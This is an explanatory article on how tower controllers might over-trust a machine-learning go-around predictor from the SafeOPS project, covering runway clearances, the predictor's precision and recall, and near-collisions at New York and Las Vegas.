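# Over-confident clearances: when air traffic controllers treat a landing prediction as certain

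## Final approach, go-arounds and the controller's plan

Air traffic controllers in an airport tower decide which aircraft may use a runway, and when, by giving clearances, which are permissions to land, take off, line up on the runway or cross it. Many clearances depend on what the controller expects the next arriving aircraft to do, which is nearly always to land. About three times in a thousand, the aircraft instead makes a go-around: it breaks off the landing and climbs away, to try again or divert to another airport. Researchers have built machine-learning predictors that estimate during the approach whether an aircraft will land or go around. A controller who treats such an estimate as a fact may give a clearance too early or stop preparing for the other outcome.

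Suppose a busy runway handles one departure in each gap between arrivals. A departing aircraft is waiting on the runway for take-off clearance, and the next arrival is 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) out. The arrival's symbol on the radar screen would change colour if the predictor found a go-around likely, and it has not changed. The controller concludes that the arrival will land, clears the departure for take-off and turns to the next aircraft in the queue, without working out where the arrival would go if it had to climb. The arrival then goes around. Both aircraft are now climbing away from the same runway, with the arrival gaining on the departure ahead of it, and the controller has no plan for keeping them apart.

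The scene is hypothetical. It is based on a risk that Abate and Humm (2022) described in *D3.2 Integrated risk framework* for SafeOPS, a European research project. Controllers never used the project's prototype predictor on live traffic. The take-off clearance in the scene is ordinary, and a controller with no predictor might well have given it too, but that controller would have had a plan ready for the go-around.

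### From the first call to the landing

Final approach is the last stretch of a flight, when the aircraft descends in line with the runway. The approach controller hands the aircraft to the tower roughly 8 to 12 nautical miles before the runway threshold, where the landing surface begins, according to *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023). The tower controllers interviewed for *D3.3 Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) put their first contact with the aircraft somewhat later, at 8 to 4 nautical miles depending on the runway. At 140 knots, an ordinary approach speed for an airliner, the aircraft is then about 3.4 to 1.7 minutes from the threshold.

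In a series of workshops, Humm and Abate worked through the steps of a final approach with controllers. The controller first checks that the runway is empty by looking out of the window and at the ground radar. The controller then checks whether the next departure is ready to go, using the electronic flight strip system, a second screen that lists the flights and their status. The distance and speed of the arriving aircraft show whether the departure can leave ahead of it. If it can, the controller clears the departure and watches it line up and roll, while still following the arrival on the radar. The controller also has to consider the wind, and the weight class of both aircraft, because a heavy aircraft leaves a wake of rotating air that can upset a lighter one behind it. When the departure is out of the way, the controller gives the arriving crew the wind and any other relevant information,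 clears them to land and marks the clearance on the flight strip.

Abate and Humm sort the same work into four functions:

- Runway management means that only one aircraft, vehicle or person uses the runway at a time, and that the controller gives the clearances to bring this about.
- Separation monitoring means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance, height or time apart.
- Wake monitoring keeps lighter aircraft out of the wake of heavier ones.
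- Trajectory management means giving an aircraft a heading or an altitude when its planned route would bring it too close to other traffic, to a wake or to high ground.

In a go-around all four continue, with less time for each.

### Who breaks off a landing, and when the controller learns of it

Either the crew or the controller can decide on a go-around. The crew may do so because the approach is unstable, for instance when the aircraft is too fast or too high to land safely, or because the wind is too strong. They may also notice that the controller has cleared them to land on the wrong runway or a closed one. The controller orders a go-around when something is still on the runway, such as a departing aircraft that was slow to take off. Humm and Abate's controllers allow for a go-around from the start of final approach until the aircraft has touched down and begun to brake.

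After breaking off the approach, the aircraft follows the missed approach procedure, a published route and altitude for that runway, unless the controller orders something else. Pilots and controllers both train for this. Abate and Humm insist that a go-around is a barrier that keeps a bad approach or an occupied runway from leading to something worse, and not an accident, an incident or a step towards either. The controllers they spoke to also saw go-arounds as a normal part of the job.

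Surrounding traffic makes some go-arounds difficult. A departure that has just left the runway may be about to turn across the missed approach route, and the aircraft going around, already flying fast, soon catches up with it. Most go-arounds do not meet this combination. In a first estimate for their two airports, Beller and colleagues found that the relevant weather prevails for about 25% of operating time, traffic is dense enough for 25% to 50%, and the routes conflict for 10% to 25%. If those conditions were independent, all of them would hold for 0.6% to 3% of the time. They may well not be independent, so this range is only a rough guide to how rare the difficult case is.

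Abate and Humm write that word of a go-around might reach the controller several tens of seconds after it began. The crew is busy during a go-around and follows the maxim "aviate, navigate, communicate", which means flying the aircraft first, then seeing to its route, and only then talking on the radio. The estimate comes from the task analysis with controllers, so it is better read as practitioners' experience than as a measurement. A delay of that length would take up a large part of the time available, since an aircraft at 140 knots covers the last 4 nautical miles in about 100 seconds.

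A controller who is looking can see signs of a go-around before the pilots report it. The radar shows a change in speed or rate of descent, and in clear weather the aircraft is visible. According to CORDIS's *From Prediction to Decision Support*, a summary of the project on the European Commission's research portal, controllers today recognise a go-around from these signs and from the pilots' call, and they handle it reactively. In practice, they start to respond once they have acknowledged the call.

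The controller then checks the position, speed, intended route and wake category of everything nearby, especially the aircraft that has just taken off. To keep the departure apart from the aircraft going around, the controller can hold the departure low or have it climb straight ahead instead of turning. Humm and Abate describe a departure restricted to 4,000 feet beneath a missed approach altitude of 5,000 feet. The controller can also turn the aircraft that is going around, but tends to avoid this because its crew is already busy. The controller must also inform other controllers, update flight strips and hand the aircraft back to a colleague, who will fit it into the queue for another approach. SafeOPS aimed to let controllers do some of this work before the go-around begins.

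### Two rules and a plan B

Abate and Humm name two principles that all controllers learn in training: "never base control on assumption" and "never clear a potential conflict".

A runway crossing shows what the rules require. Suppose an arriving aircraft is close in but has no landing clearance yet, another aircraft is waiting to cross the runway, and the controller has reason to think the arrival will go around. Letting the other aircraft cross would break both rules, because the crossing would be safe only if the controller's guess about the arrival were right. If the arrival is much further out, the controller can let the aircraft cross, tell the arriving crew about it and warn them that their landing clearance will come late. This is acceptable because there is time for the runway to clear whatever the arrival does.

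Taken literally, the rule against assumptions would also forbid much everyday practice. A controller who lets an aircraft depart ahead of an arrival assumes, in some sense, that the arrival will land. Abate and Humm acknowledge this about present-day operations and explain why it is almost unavoidable. If controllers treated every approach as a possible go-around, they would need a huge gap before letting a heavy aircraft depart in front of a lighter arrival, which would cause delays and reduce the airport's capacity.

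Controllers make up for the missing distance with preparation. They learn in training to always have a plan B in case the arriving aircraft goes around. In the scene at the start, the plan might consist of a heading for the arrival, an altitude limit for the departure and the name of the colleague to call. The controller can radio part of it beforehand, as a conditional instruction to turn at once if there is a go-around. An aircraft that follows this instruction after going around within the last 2 nautical miles may have to turn or climb steeply, because it has little flying time left before it reaches the wake ahead.

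The take-off clearance is therefore acceptable partly because the controller has a plan B. Giving the same clearance without one reduces the safety margin, although someone watching the runway would see no difference until an aircraft went around.

### The SafeOPS project

SafeOPS studied what would change if tower controllers had a forecast of go-arounds. It was funded under the EU's Horizon 2020 programme by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European body for modernising air traffic management. The Technical University of Munich coordinated the project, Deep Blue led the study of risk and human factors, and Innaxis led the machine learning. DFS, the German air navigation service provider, supplied controllers, and the airlines Iberia and Pegasus contributed operational experience. The project had a management plan by March 2021 and finished at the end of 2022. Its data and controllers came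 from two major European airports, which the reports call Airport 1 and Airport 2. It produced a prototype predictor trained on nearly two years of flight-tracking data and weather reports, a risk model, trial displays and a simple simulation in which controllers handled a few set situations. It did not produce an operational tool. Beller and colleagues write that the project never investigated whether the predictor could run in real time. They place the concept at level 2 on the technology readiness scale, which measures maturity, and say that level is still incomplete. The people who developed the concept also wrote these assessments, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable ones.

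### Precision, recall and base rate

Three quantities describe how far a controller could rely on such a predictor, which warns the controller by displaying a message that a go-around is likely. The base rate is the share of all approaches that end in a go-around. Precision is the share of warnings followed by a go-around. Recall is the share of go-arounds for which the predictor gave a warning.

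Humm and Abate worked out how the first version of the predictor would perform in 10,000 approaches at each airport, with estimates made 4 nautical miles from the runway.

| In 10,000 approaches | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-arounds with a warning | 14–15 | 7–8 |
| Go-arounds without a warning (missed go-arounds) | 20–21 | 27–28 |
| Landings with a warning (false warnings) | 2 | 1 |
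| Landings without a warning | 9,963 | 9,964 |

The first two rows add up to 35 go-arounds, so the base rate is 35 in 10,000, or 0.35%. The rate is slightly lower in Beller and colleagues' final data set, at 32.7 in 10,000 for Airport 1 and 28.5 for Airport 2.

Precision is the share of approaches with a warning that end in a go-around. At Airport 1, about 15 of the roughly 17 approaches with a warning do. The unrounded counts give a precision of 90% at Airport 1 and 91% at Airport 2. Recall is the share of the 35 go-arounds for which the predictor gave a warning, which is 43% at Airport 1 and 21% at Airport 2.

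A predictor can thus be right nine times out of ten when it gives a warning and still miss most go-arounds. Because go-arounds are rare, overall accuracy is also a nearly worthless measure. A screen that never showed a warning would be correct for 9,965 of 10,000 approaches but would miss all 35 go-arounds.

### Too much trust, in either direction

Abate and Humm write that a prediction could give controllers an "inflated confidence" that an aircraft will definitely go around or definitely land, but they considered this highly unlikely.

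A controller over-trusts a go-around warning when they assume the arriving aircraft will not need the runway and let another aircraft cross. If the warning is false, the arrival comes in to land on an occupied runway. This is the same as the crossing case, except that the guess comes from the predictor.

Over-trust in a landing begins when the predictor shows no go-around warning and the controller takes this as a forecast that the aircraft will land. Beller and colleagues say that, at the accuracy they achieved, a missing warning is no basis for a line-up or take-off clearance, and that the controller should follow current procedures.

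The main subject here is controllers treating a landing as certain when it isn't. According to the table, a controller would see a warning on about 8 to 17 of every 10,000 approaches, and each warning would stand out. On the rest, the display would show nothing, and nearly all of those aircraft would land.

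## Clearances that depend on the arriving aircraft landing

While the display shows no warning, the controller continues to decide what every other aircraft near the runway may do. The training rules forbid the few clearances that would be dangerous unless the arriving aircraft landed. Many more are safe as long as the controller is ready for the arrival not to land. Controllers give such clearances all day, and they would lose that readiness if they were too confident that the arrival would land.

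### A take-off ahead of the arrival

On a busy runway that serves both arrivals and departures, the controller fits one take-off into each gap between landings. Abate and Humm put the gap at about 4 nautical miles between medium-weight aircraft, and at 5 to 6 nautical miles when the aircraft differ in wake category. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers 4 nautical miles in roughly 100 seconds. In that time, the previous arrival has to land, slow down and leave the runway, and the departure has to line up, accelerate and lift off.

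The departure climbs away while the arrival brakes, unless the arrival goes around. Then both aircraft climb in the same direction, and the controller needs a backup plan immediately. Cancelling the take-off is rarely an option. The controllers whom Abate and Humm consulted considered an aborted take-off harder to handle than two aircraft in the air, even with little space between them.

The danger grows when the departure's route meets the missed approach path. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, by Beller, Özer and colleagues, bases a simulation on such a pair of routes from the published charts for Munich. Both routes climb straight ahead and then turn left. The departure turns at 1,900 feet or 1.5 nautical miles from a radio beacon, whichever comes later, and the missed approach turns at 1,900 feet or 1 nautical mile from the same beacon.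 An aircraft that goes around behind this departure therefore follows it into almost the same turn.

### Other runways and light traffic

Two runways can converge without touching, so that their extended centre lines cross beyond the runway ends. A landing on one and a take-off from the other do not conflict as long as the arrival stops on its runway. If the arrival goes around, it flies past the end of the runway and may cross the departure's path.

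At such airports, two controllers may also split the work. The magazine Flying reported on five American incidents of this type, and in each one two tower controllers handled the two aircraft on different radio frequencies. The controller who clears the departure may then have no radio contact with the arriving aircraft, so a backup plan works only if both controllers act on it.

Light aircraft and helicopters can conflict with an arrival without going near the runway. They often fly under visual flight rules, meaning the pilot navigates and avoids other aircraft by sight, and some cross the area into which an arrival would climb after a go-around. There is no conflict if the arrival lands, but if it goes around, they block the published missed approach route and the controller can't simply let the arrival follow it.

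The controllers in Abate and Humm's study said that a police or rescue helicopter in that area, for example, might in theory make them stop a take-off already under way, as might an arriving aircraft that had trouble manoeuvring or communicating. They called the scenario very speculative.

### Crossing the runway on the strength of a warning

Conversely, a go-around warning can lead a controller to clear a runway crossing that is safe only if the arriving aircraft goes around. If the warning is false, the controller or the crew has to notice in time that the runway is occupied. Abate and Humm write that this hazard would not exist without the predictor.

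They still considered it very unlikely. Once the arrival is cleared to land, a second clearance for the same runway would be a violation, and they thought no controller would give one. Before then, the training rules forbid a crossing close ahead of the arrival, and a controller doesn't need a forecast to allow a crossing with time to spare.

Beller and colleagues saw similar caution when they ran their simulation with five controllers in the summer of 2022. When the warning came at 6 nautical miles, the controllers kept the next departure off the runway and still cleared the arrival to land. When it came at 4 nautical miles, the departure was already on the runway. The controllers withheld its take-off clearance, which left the runway blocked, so they ordered the arrival to go around.

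The controllers thus used the warning as a reason to hold other traffic back. When the warning at 4 nautical miles was false, their order turned a normal landing into a go-around. The two aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart in height, but the arriving aircraft had to make a second approach. The result is mildly reassuring about runway crossings, but only five controllers took part and no scenario included an aircraft that needed to cross.

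### How far the rules allow anticipation

*PANS-ATM* (2016), also known as Doc 4444, contains the international air traffic control procedures published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under these procedures, a landing aircraft should not normally cross the runway threshold until the departing aircraft ahead of it has passed the far end of the runway or started a turn, and until any aircraft that landed just before it has left the runway.

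The controller may give the landing clearance before this happens if there is "reasonable assurance" that the spacing will exist when the arrival crosses the threshold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, has a similar rule in Order 7110.65. A controller may give a landing clearance after watching the aircraft and determining that the required spacing will exist at the threshold.

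Both rules allow the controller to anticipate that the aircraft ahead will be out of the way in time. That judgement can go wrong, as in the near-collision at Austin, Texas, on 4 February 2023, when a FedEx Boeing 767 came in to land in fog while a Southwest Boeing 737 was still taking off from the same runway. The danger came from the timing of the departure, and it would have been greatest if the FedEx aircraft had landed as planned.

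The airport had no surface detection equipment to show where aircraft were on the ground, and investigators listed the FAA's failure to require it as a contributing factor, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Proposes More Training, Tech After Southwest and FedEx Jets Near-Miss*. In *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, asked for more training in low-visibility operations at all operating control towers.

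Neither rule lets a controller count on the arrival landing, but these passages don't require the spacing to leave room for a go-around. Some rules do require that room. An Australian training guide, Bob Tait's *Controlled airspace*, lists several conditions under which an arrival may cross the threshold behind a departure. One requires the departure to be beyond the point where the arrival would finish its landing roll, with enough distance left to manoeuvre safely in a missed approach.

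A go-around also changes which minimum applies. As long as the arrival is going to land, only the runway spacing applies, and the two aircraft may be quite close together. Once the arrival goes around and both aircraft are airborne, they must be 3 nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically, under the Doc 4444 provisions that Beller and colleagues cite. Two aircraft that met the rules a moment earlier can therefore be too close as soon as the go-around begins, and the controller has to restore the minimum.

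### From 6 nautical miles to the runway

The table below shows an arrival flying at a constant ground speed of 140 knots, or about 26 seconds per nautical mile. Except for the last row, the events come from a go-around that Beller and colleagues simulated as an example of present-day practice. They assumed cloud and a gap of 5 nautical miles between arrivals, and their arrival flew at 135 knots.

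| Arrival's position | Time from the threshold | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 6 NM out | 154 s before | The departure waits beside the runway for the previous arrival to land |
| 5 NM out | 129 s before | The previous arrival crosses the threshold |
| 4 NM out | 103 s before | The departure has a line-up clearance but no take-off clearance |
| 2.7 NM out | 69 s before | The controller clears the departure for take-off |
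| 2 NM out | 51 s before | The departure is accelerating |
| 0.9 NM out | 23 s before | The arrival begins its go-around, shortly after the departure has lifted off |
| 0.3 NM past the threshold | 7 s after | The controller gives a first instruction, if the crew's call comes 30 s into the go-around |

Beller and colleagues give no time for the first instruction, so the last row uses an illustrative 30 seconds for the delay of "several tens of seconds" that Abate and Humm describe. By then the arriving aircraft is above the runway and still behind the departing one. A controller who spots the go-around on the radar could be ready sooner.

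The SafeOPS predictor made estimates at 6, 4 and 2 nautical miles. The estimate at 4 nautical miles comes about 33 seconds before the take-off clearance, so it is the last one a controller could consult before clearing the departure. If the display shows no warning at that point, an over-trusting controller may take this as confirmation that the gap is safe. A warning at 2 nautical miles would come 18 seconds after the clearance. In the simulation, controllers who received a warning that late handled the go-around just as they would have without one.

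In the present-day go-around, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other with less than 300 metres between them vertically, so both separation minima were broken for a time. At one point the height difference was 48 metres. The controller took three actions that a normal landing would not have needed: turning the arrival to a heading of 180 degrees, telling the departure to continue straight ahead and coordinating the changes with a colleague.

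The controllers deliberately made this case difficult by choosing 0.9 nautical miles as the starting point. The departure is then flying about as fast as the arrival, which brings the two closest together. The controllers can hardly have been surprised by the go-around, so the distance of 1.93 nautical miles probably reflects a controller who was ready. A controller who first had to work out a heading would lose time, and at 140 knots the arrival covers about 0.4 nautical miles in ten seconds.

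Beller and colleagues assumed, without simulating it, that a go-around the predictor missed would unfold like a go-around today. That is reasonable if controllers prepare for every approach as they do now, but it ignores the possibility that they might prepare less when they get no warning.

### New York, July 2008

Departures have conflicted with go-arounds in real incidents, although none of those described here involved a predictor. One incident took place at John F. Kennedy International Airport on the evening of 5 July 2008. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the times to the second.

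A LAN Boeing 767 was waiting to take off from runway 13R. A Cayman Airways Boeing 737 was approaching runway 22L. The runways do not cross, but the flight paths do. At 20:34:50 the 737 reported passing a point 5 miles from the airport, and its controller cleared it to land. Four seconds later another controller cleared the 767 for take-off.

At 20:35:47, 53 seconds after the take-off clearance, the crew of the 737 transmitted only their call sign, and they did so again five seconds later. At 20:36:00 the controller began to order a right turn, then broke off and told them to stay at 1,000 feet. At 20:36:12 the controller ordered a quick left turn and said there was traffic "on departure roll". The two aircraft, with 285 people on board, came within 0.57 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

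The crew later said they had gone around because they were "a bit high". In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the tower's failure to comply with FAA separation requirements and poor judgement by the second controller, who had cleared the 767 "without accounting for the possibility of a go-around". Investigators interviewed this controller, but their report contains no statement from the controller about what they expected the 737 to do. The report therefore establishes that the clearance made no allowance for a go-around, but not that the controller was sure the 737 would land. The controller may instead have overlooked the possibility of a go-around.

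The response was also flawed. The 1,000-foot altitude came from the airport's standard go-around procedure, but the 737 entered an area where controllers were not supposed to direct aircraft below 1,400 feet. The airport reported this as an operational error and attributed it to the procedure rather than to the controller.

A similar event followed on 11 July, while investigators were still working on the first. A Delta flight reported a go-around about 1.5 miles from runway 22L while a Comair flight was departing from 13R. The two aircraft passed 0.44 nautical miles apart horizontally and 800 feet apart vertically. The FAA's regional director then stopped the use of these converging runways until the airport had a plan that complied with the rules.

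Neither pair came close enough to meet the FAA's own definition of a near mid-air collision by distance, which is less than 500 feet.

### Las Vegas and the 2013 recommendation

On 1 July 2013 the NTSB asked the FAA to change its procedures because of five other near-collisions. Associated Press' *Changes urged after 5 near airline collisions* (2013) lists four in 2012 (two at Las Vegas, one at New York and one at Charlotte) and one at Las Vegas in 2006. In each case at least one crew had to change course quickly.

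In one of the Las Vegas cases, on 26 April 2012, an Airbus A320 that was going around came within 0.3 nautical miles horizontally and 100 feet vertically of a departing Learjet 60, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report. The NTSB found that a lack of procedures for keeping such aircraft apart had contributed to the incident.

Aviation Today (2013) attributed the problem to a gap in the rules. The FAA had specific requirements for two aircraft departing on intersecting flight paths, but it did not forbid controllers to clear an aircraft to land when a go-around would put it on a collision course with another. The NTSB wanted similar separation standards for an arrival that goes around, and Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Seeks Go-Around Changes from FAA* (2013) prints the wording of its recommendation. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the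 NTSB's 2008 finding that the New York tower had broken an existing requirement. By 2013 the NTSB was placing more of the responsibility on the rules than on individual controllers.

Three days after the recommendation, it happened again at Las Vegas. *Aviation Accident Summary OPS13IA071* reproduces the NTSB's account. The approach controller told a Southwest Boeing 737 to contact the tower at 17:08:14, but the crew did not call until 17:11:53. By then they were over runway 25L, and they said they were going around because of a 20-knot tailwind. Fifty-four seconds before that call, another controller had cleared a Gulfstream business jet for take-off from runway 19R.

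The 737's controller immediately told its crew about the Gulfstream and, 16 seconds after they called, instructed them to climb to 7,000 feet. The Gulfstream's controller warned its pilot about the 737 and said "stay low". The pilot agreed, but within half a minute of the warning reported that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system was calling for action and that the Gulfstream was climbing. The aircraft passed about 0.21 nautical miles apart horizontally and 400 to 500 feet apart vertically.

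In this case the NTSB blamed the FAA's inadequate procedures and its failure to correct a known problem. It made no finding about what either controller expected. The arriving crew first called about the go-around less than a minute after the take-off clearance. In New York the arriving crew's first call also came in less than a minute, but it gave only a call sign. In the simulation, the go-around began about 46 seconds after the clearance. If a controller starts to plan only when the crew calls, the departing aircraft is already rolling or in the air.

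The FAA responded with *Converging Runway Operations* (2014), a notice that took effect on 15 January that year. It mentions airports where aircraft had passed within 14 seconds of each other through the point where their flight paths meet. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers little more than half a nautical mile in that time.

The notice applied first to seven airports, including Las Vegas, Charlotte and Kennedy, then to ten more in April and to the remaining affected airports in July. It covers runways that do not intersect but whose centre lines meet within 1 nautical mile of the runway ends. Local procedures must ensure that an arrival going around does not conflict with a departure from the other runway. Facility air traffic managers choose the tools for this, and the notice requires a yearly evaluation of the procedures.

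Under these procedures, the controller has to release the departure at a time that is safe even if the arrival goes around, so a forecast of a landing would be no reason to release it sooner. The notice does not apply these procedures to a departure on the same runway as the arrival, which is the situation SafeOPS simulated.

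## How go-around predictors work and what a missing warning means

When a predictor gives no warning, the probability of a landing depends on what share of go-arounds the predictor catches and how rare go-arounds are. The published results for the SafeOPS predictor are detailed enough to estimate that probability.

### From position reports to a warning

Hernández, Beller and colleagues describe the first version of the predictor in *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (2022). They trained separate models for Frankfurt and Munich. Their results at 4 nautical miles are identical to those Humm and Abate give for Airport 1 and Airport 2, so these must be Frankfurt and Munich respectively.

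The models learned from freely available ADS-B signals, in which aircraft broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed, and from METARs, which are routine airport weather reports. The data ran from April 2018 to February 2020 and contained 370,855 approaches to Frankfurt, including 1,318 go-arounds, and 219,488 approaches to Munich, including 773 go-arounds. An airline's own flight recordings would describe each approach better, but tower controllers cannot get them in real time.

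To train a model, the researchers had to label each past approach as a "landing" or a "go-around". They used an algorithm that followed each flight through its phases and marked a go-around when an aircraft on approach began to climb and gain ground speed.

Each approach also needed a description in numbers and categories, which machine-learning researchers call features. Humm and Abate's account of the first version counts 32 of them, in four groups:

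- Flight features include the wake category, the hour, the week of the year and whether this is the aircraft's first attempt to land.
- Weather features include wind, visibility, temperature and the height of the cloud base.
- Approach features include ground speed, rate of descent, altitude and distance off the runway's centre line, sampled every half nautical mile from 10 nautical miles inwards.
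- Airport features include the number of departures, arrivals and go-arounds in the past 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and the time since the last aircraft used the runway.

One of the approach features combines height and speed into the aircraft's energy per kilogram:

E = gh + ½V²

Here h is the altitude, V the ground speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft has to lose this energy before it can stop on the runway, and excess speed adds to it just as excess height does. An aircraft flying at 160 knots instead of 140 has as much excess energy as one that is about 80 metres too high.

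The model is a large set of decision trees. A decision tree sorts approaches by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ground speed at 4 nautical miles was above a certain value. In gradient boosting, the software adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Together the trees give a probability of a go-around, and the controller sees a warning if that probability is above a set threshold.

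Hernández and colleagues compared nine types of model before choosing LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program. Only 6% to 7% of the warnings from naive Bayes, one of the simplest types, were right. Several tree-based models performed about equally well, but LightGBM was much faster to train.

Go-arounds are so rare that a model could score well in training by never predicting one. The researchers therefore added artificial go-arounds, each a blend of two similar real ones, until there were about 5 for every 100 landings. They also tried discarding some of the landings and penalising missed go-arounds more heavily. With these two measures, the model correctly predicted more go-arounds but gave so many more false warnings that the researchers dropped both.

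They had agreed with controllers and pilots to keep false warnings to a minimum, even if this meant catching fewer go-arounds. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, controllers accepted that the predictor would miss some go-arounds as long as those it did predict carried 90% confidence. The low recall is therefore partly a design choice that makes warnings more reliable but makes a missing warning weaker evidence that the aircraft will land.

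### Go-arounds that the data cannot reveal

About 98% of the go-arounds in the SafeOPS data began after the aircraft had passed the 2-nautical-mile point. An estimate made at 4 nautical miles therefore comes at least 50 seconds before nearly all of them, and in some cases the cause doesn't exist yet. For example, the wind may still be steady or the runway still clear.

The model has especially little information for predicting go-arounds ordered by the controller. Humm and Abate write that the data describe only the aircraft's performance on the approach, so the model can at best predict go-arounds that the crew initiates. The time since the last departure is a weak sign of a crowded runway, but the model has no data on ground traffic. The labelling algorithm, however, uses only the flight path, so it would count a go-around ordered by the controller like any other. Some of the misses are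 therefore go-arounds that the model had no means of predicting.

When controllers clear a departure, they can't foresee whether they will have to order the next arrival to go around. If the departing aircraft is slow to take off, they may have to give that order a minute later. The two aircraft may then be close together, and nothing in the arrival's approach would have produced a warning.

Crews' decisions are also hard to predict. Hernández and colleagues cite estimates that 2% to 5% of approaches are unstable and that only 5% to 10% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. If a predictor gave a go-around warning for every unstable approach, at least nine in ten of those warnings would be wrong. Whether a crew continues an unstable approach or goes around depends mostly on factors in the cockpit that neither data source records.

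The data are also coarse. The ADS-B records give the aircraft's state roughly every 10 seconds, and the weather reports come only every 20 minutes and use ground-level measurements. A squall that arrives between two reports will be missing from the weather features, although the model might still detect its effect on the aircraft's speed or descent.

### How many go-arounds SafeOPS caught

The table gives precision first and recall second. The last column comes from Beller and colleagues, who used results from a later version with a refined data pipeline. That version covered 227,044 approaches to Munich and 646 go-arounds.

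| Distance from the runway | Frankfurt, first version | Munich, first version | Munich, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 NM | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.85 / 0.06 | – |
| 6 NM | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.10 | 0.91 / 0.08 |
| 4 NM | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.91 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.21 |
| 2 NM | 0.91 / 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.34 |

Precision stays near 90% at every distance, but recall falls steeply as the distance grows. In the later version, recall drops from 0.34 at 2 nautical miles to 0.08 at 6. The predictor detects the most go-arounds at 2 nautical miles, but the controller can do least with its estimates there because the departing aircraft usually already has take-off clearance.

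With the refined pipeline, recall stayed the same at 4 nautical miles but fell from 0.54 to 0.34 at 2 nautical miles. The pipeline also identified fewer go-arounds than the first version, even though it covered more approaches. This suggests that the labels contain some error and that the first version's result at 2 nautical miles was too favourable.

The results also rest on few events. The first version's figures for Munich at 4 nautical miles correspond exactly to 45 warnings, 41 of them correct, in a test set with 192 go-arounds. With so few events, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, and the true recall from about 16% to 28%. The later figures correspond to a test set with 129 go-arounds. At 6 nautical miles, they imply only 11 warnings, 10 of them correct, so one more false warning would have lowered the precision from 0.91 to 0.83.

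### What a missing warning is worth

Before the predictor makes its estimate, the chance that an arrival will go around is the base rate, 35 in 10,000. If no warning appears, the chance is lower, and the base rate b, the recall r and the precision p determine by how much:

P(go-around, given no warning) = b(1 − r) / (1 − br/p)

The numerator is the share of all approaches that end in a go-around that the predictor missed. In the denominator, br is the share of approaches with a correct warning. Dividing br by the precision gives the share with any warning, right or wrong, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share without a warning.

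For Frankfurt at 4 nautical miles, the calculation is 0.0035 × 0.5719 / 0.9983, which comes to 0.0020, or 20 in 10,000. For Munich it is 0.0035 × 0.7865 / 0.9992, or about 28 in 10,000. A missing warning lowers the estimated chance of a go-around by 43% at Frankfurt and 21% at Munich. A warning changes the estimate far more, raising it from 0.35% to about 90%.

The same results look much better as percentages of correct answers. If a missing warning counts as a forecast of a landing, that forecast is right 99.80% of the time at Frankfurt and 99.72% at Munich. But a controller who assumed that every aircraft would land would be right 99.65% of the time, so the predictor adds 0.15 percentage points at Frankfurt and 0.07 at Munich.

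Because warnings are so rare, the denominator is always close to 1, and the result is close to b(1 − r). Precision therefore barely affects the chance of a go-around when there is no warning. Even if every warning at Munich were correct, that chance would still be 28 in 10,000. A controller who hears that the tool is "90% reliable" still doesn't know how likely a go-around is without a warning, if that figure is the tool's precision. To bring this risk down to 1 in 10,000, the predictor would need a recall of about 97%.

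The later version gives a similar picture with its lower base rate of 28.5 in 10,000.

| Predictor and distance | Go-arounds per 10,000 approaches | Go-arounds per 10,000 approaches without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, first version, 4 NM | 35 | 20 |
| Munich, first version, 4 NM | 35 | 28 |
| Munich, later version, 6 NM | 28.5 | 26 |
| Munich, later version, 4 NM | 28.5 | 23 |
| Munich, later version, 2 NM | 28.5 | 19 |

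One sentence in Humm and Abate's report understates how many go-arounds the model misses. Their counts show that for every 8 go-arounds with a warning, there are about 11 without one at Frankfurt and nearly 30 at Munich. But after listing these counts, they conclude that for every 8 go-arounds the model labels correctly, 1 approach labelled as a landing will go around. The ratio of correct to false warnings is close to 8 to 1, so they probably confused false warnings with missed go-arounds. If the sentence were true, the chance of a go-around when there is no warning would be about 4 in 10,000, and the display would deserve much more trust than it does.

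Hernández and colleagues write that go-arounds the tool fails to predict "do not pose a safety risk", because a go-around is a standard procedure. They assume, as Beller and colleagues do in their simulation, that when the tool gives no warning, controllers will prepare as well as they do today. They also write that researchers still need to study how the tool would affect controllers' decisions.

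### What a controller would see from day to day

At Munich, about one in 364 arrivals without a warning would end in a go-around. A controller would have an even chance of seeing 250 such arrivals in a row all land. With no predictor, the chance of 250 landings in a row would still be 42%, so the run would be weak evidence that the predictor works, even though each landing would seem to confirm it. The controller would have to count go-arounds over some 25,000 arrivals to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, the rate when there is no warning (28 in 10,000) from the overall rate (35 in 10,000).

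Experience might eventually correct the impression. At Munich, a warning would appear only once in about 1,220 arrivals, so the predictor would miss more than three go-arounds for each warning. A controller who remembered them all would learn that most go-arounds happen without a warning.

Few of those go-arounds would cause trouble, though. Beller and colleagues roughly estimated that bad weather, dense traffic and conflicting routes coincide 0.6% to 3% of the time. If go-arounds were no more common at those times than at others, a missed go-around would occur under these conditions about once in 12,000 to 60,000 arrivals. Bad weather probably makes this more frequent. Even so, a controller could work for a long time before a missed go-around made the plan B necessary.

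### Other predictors

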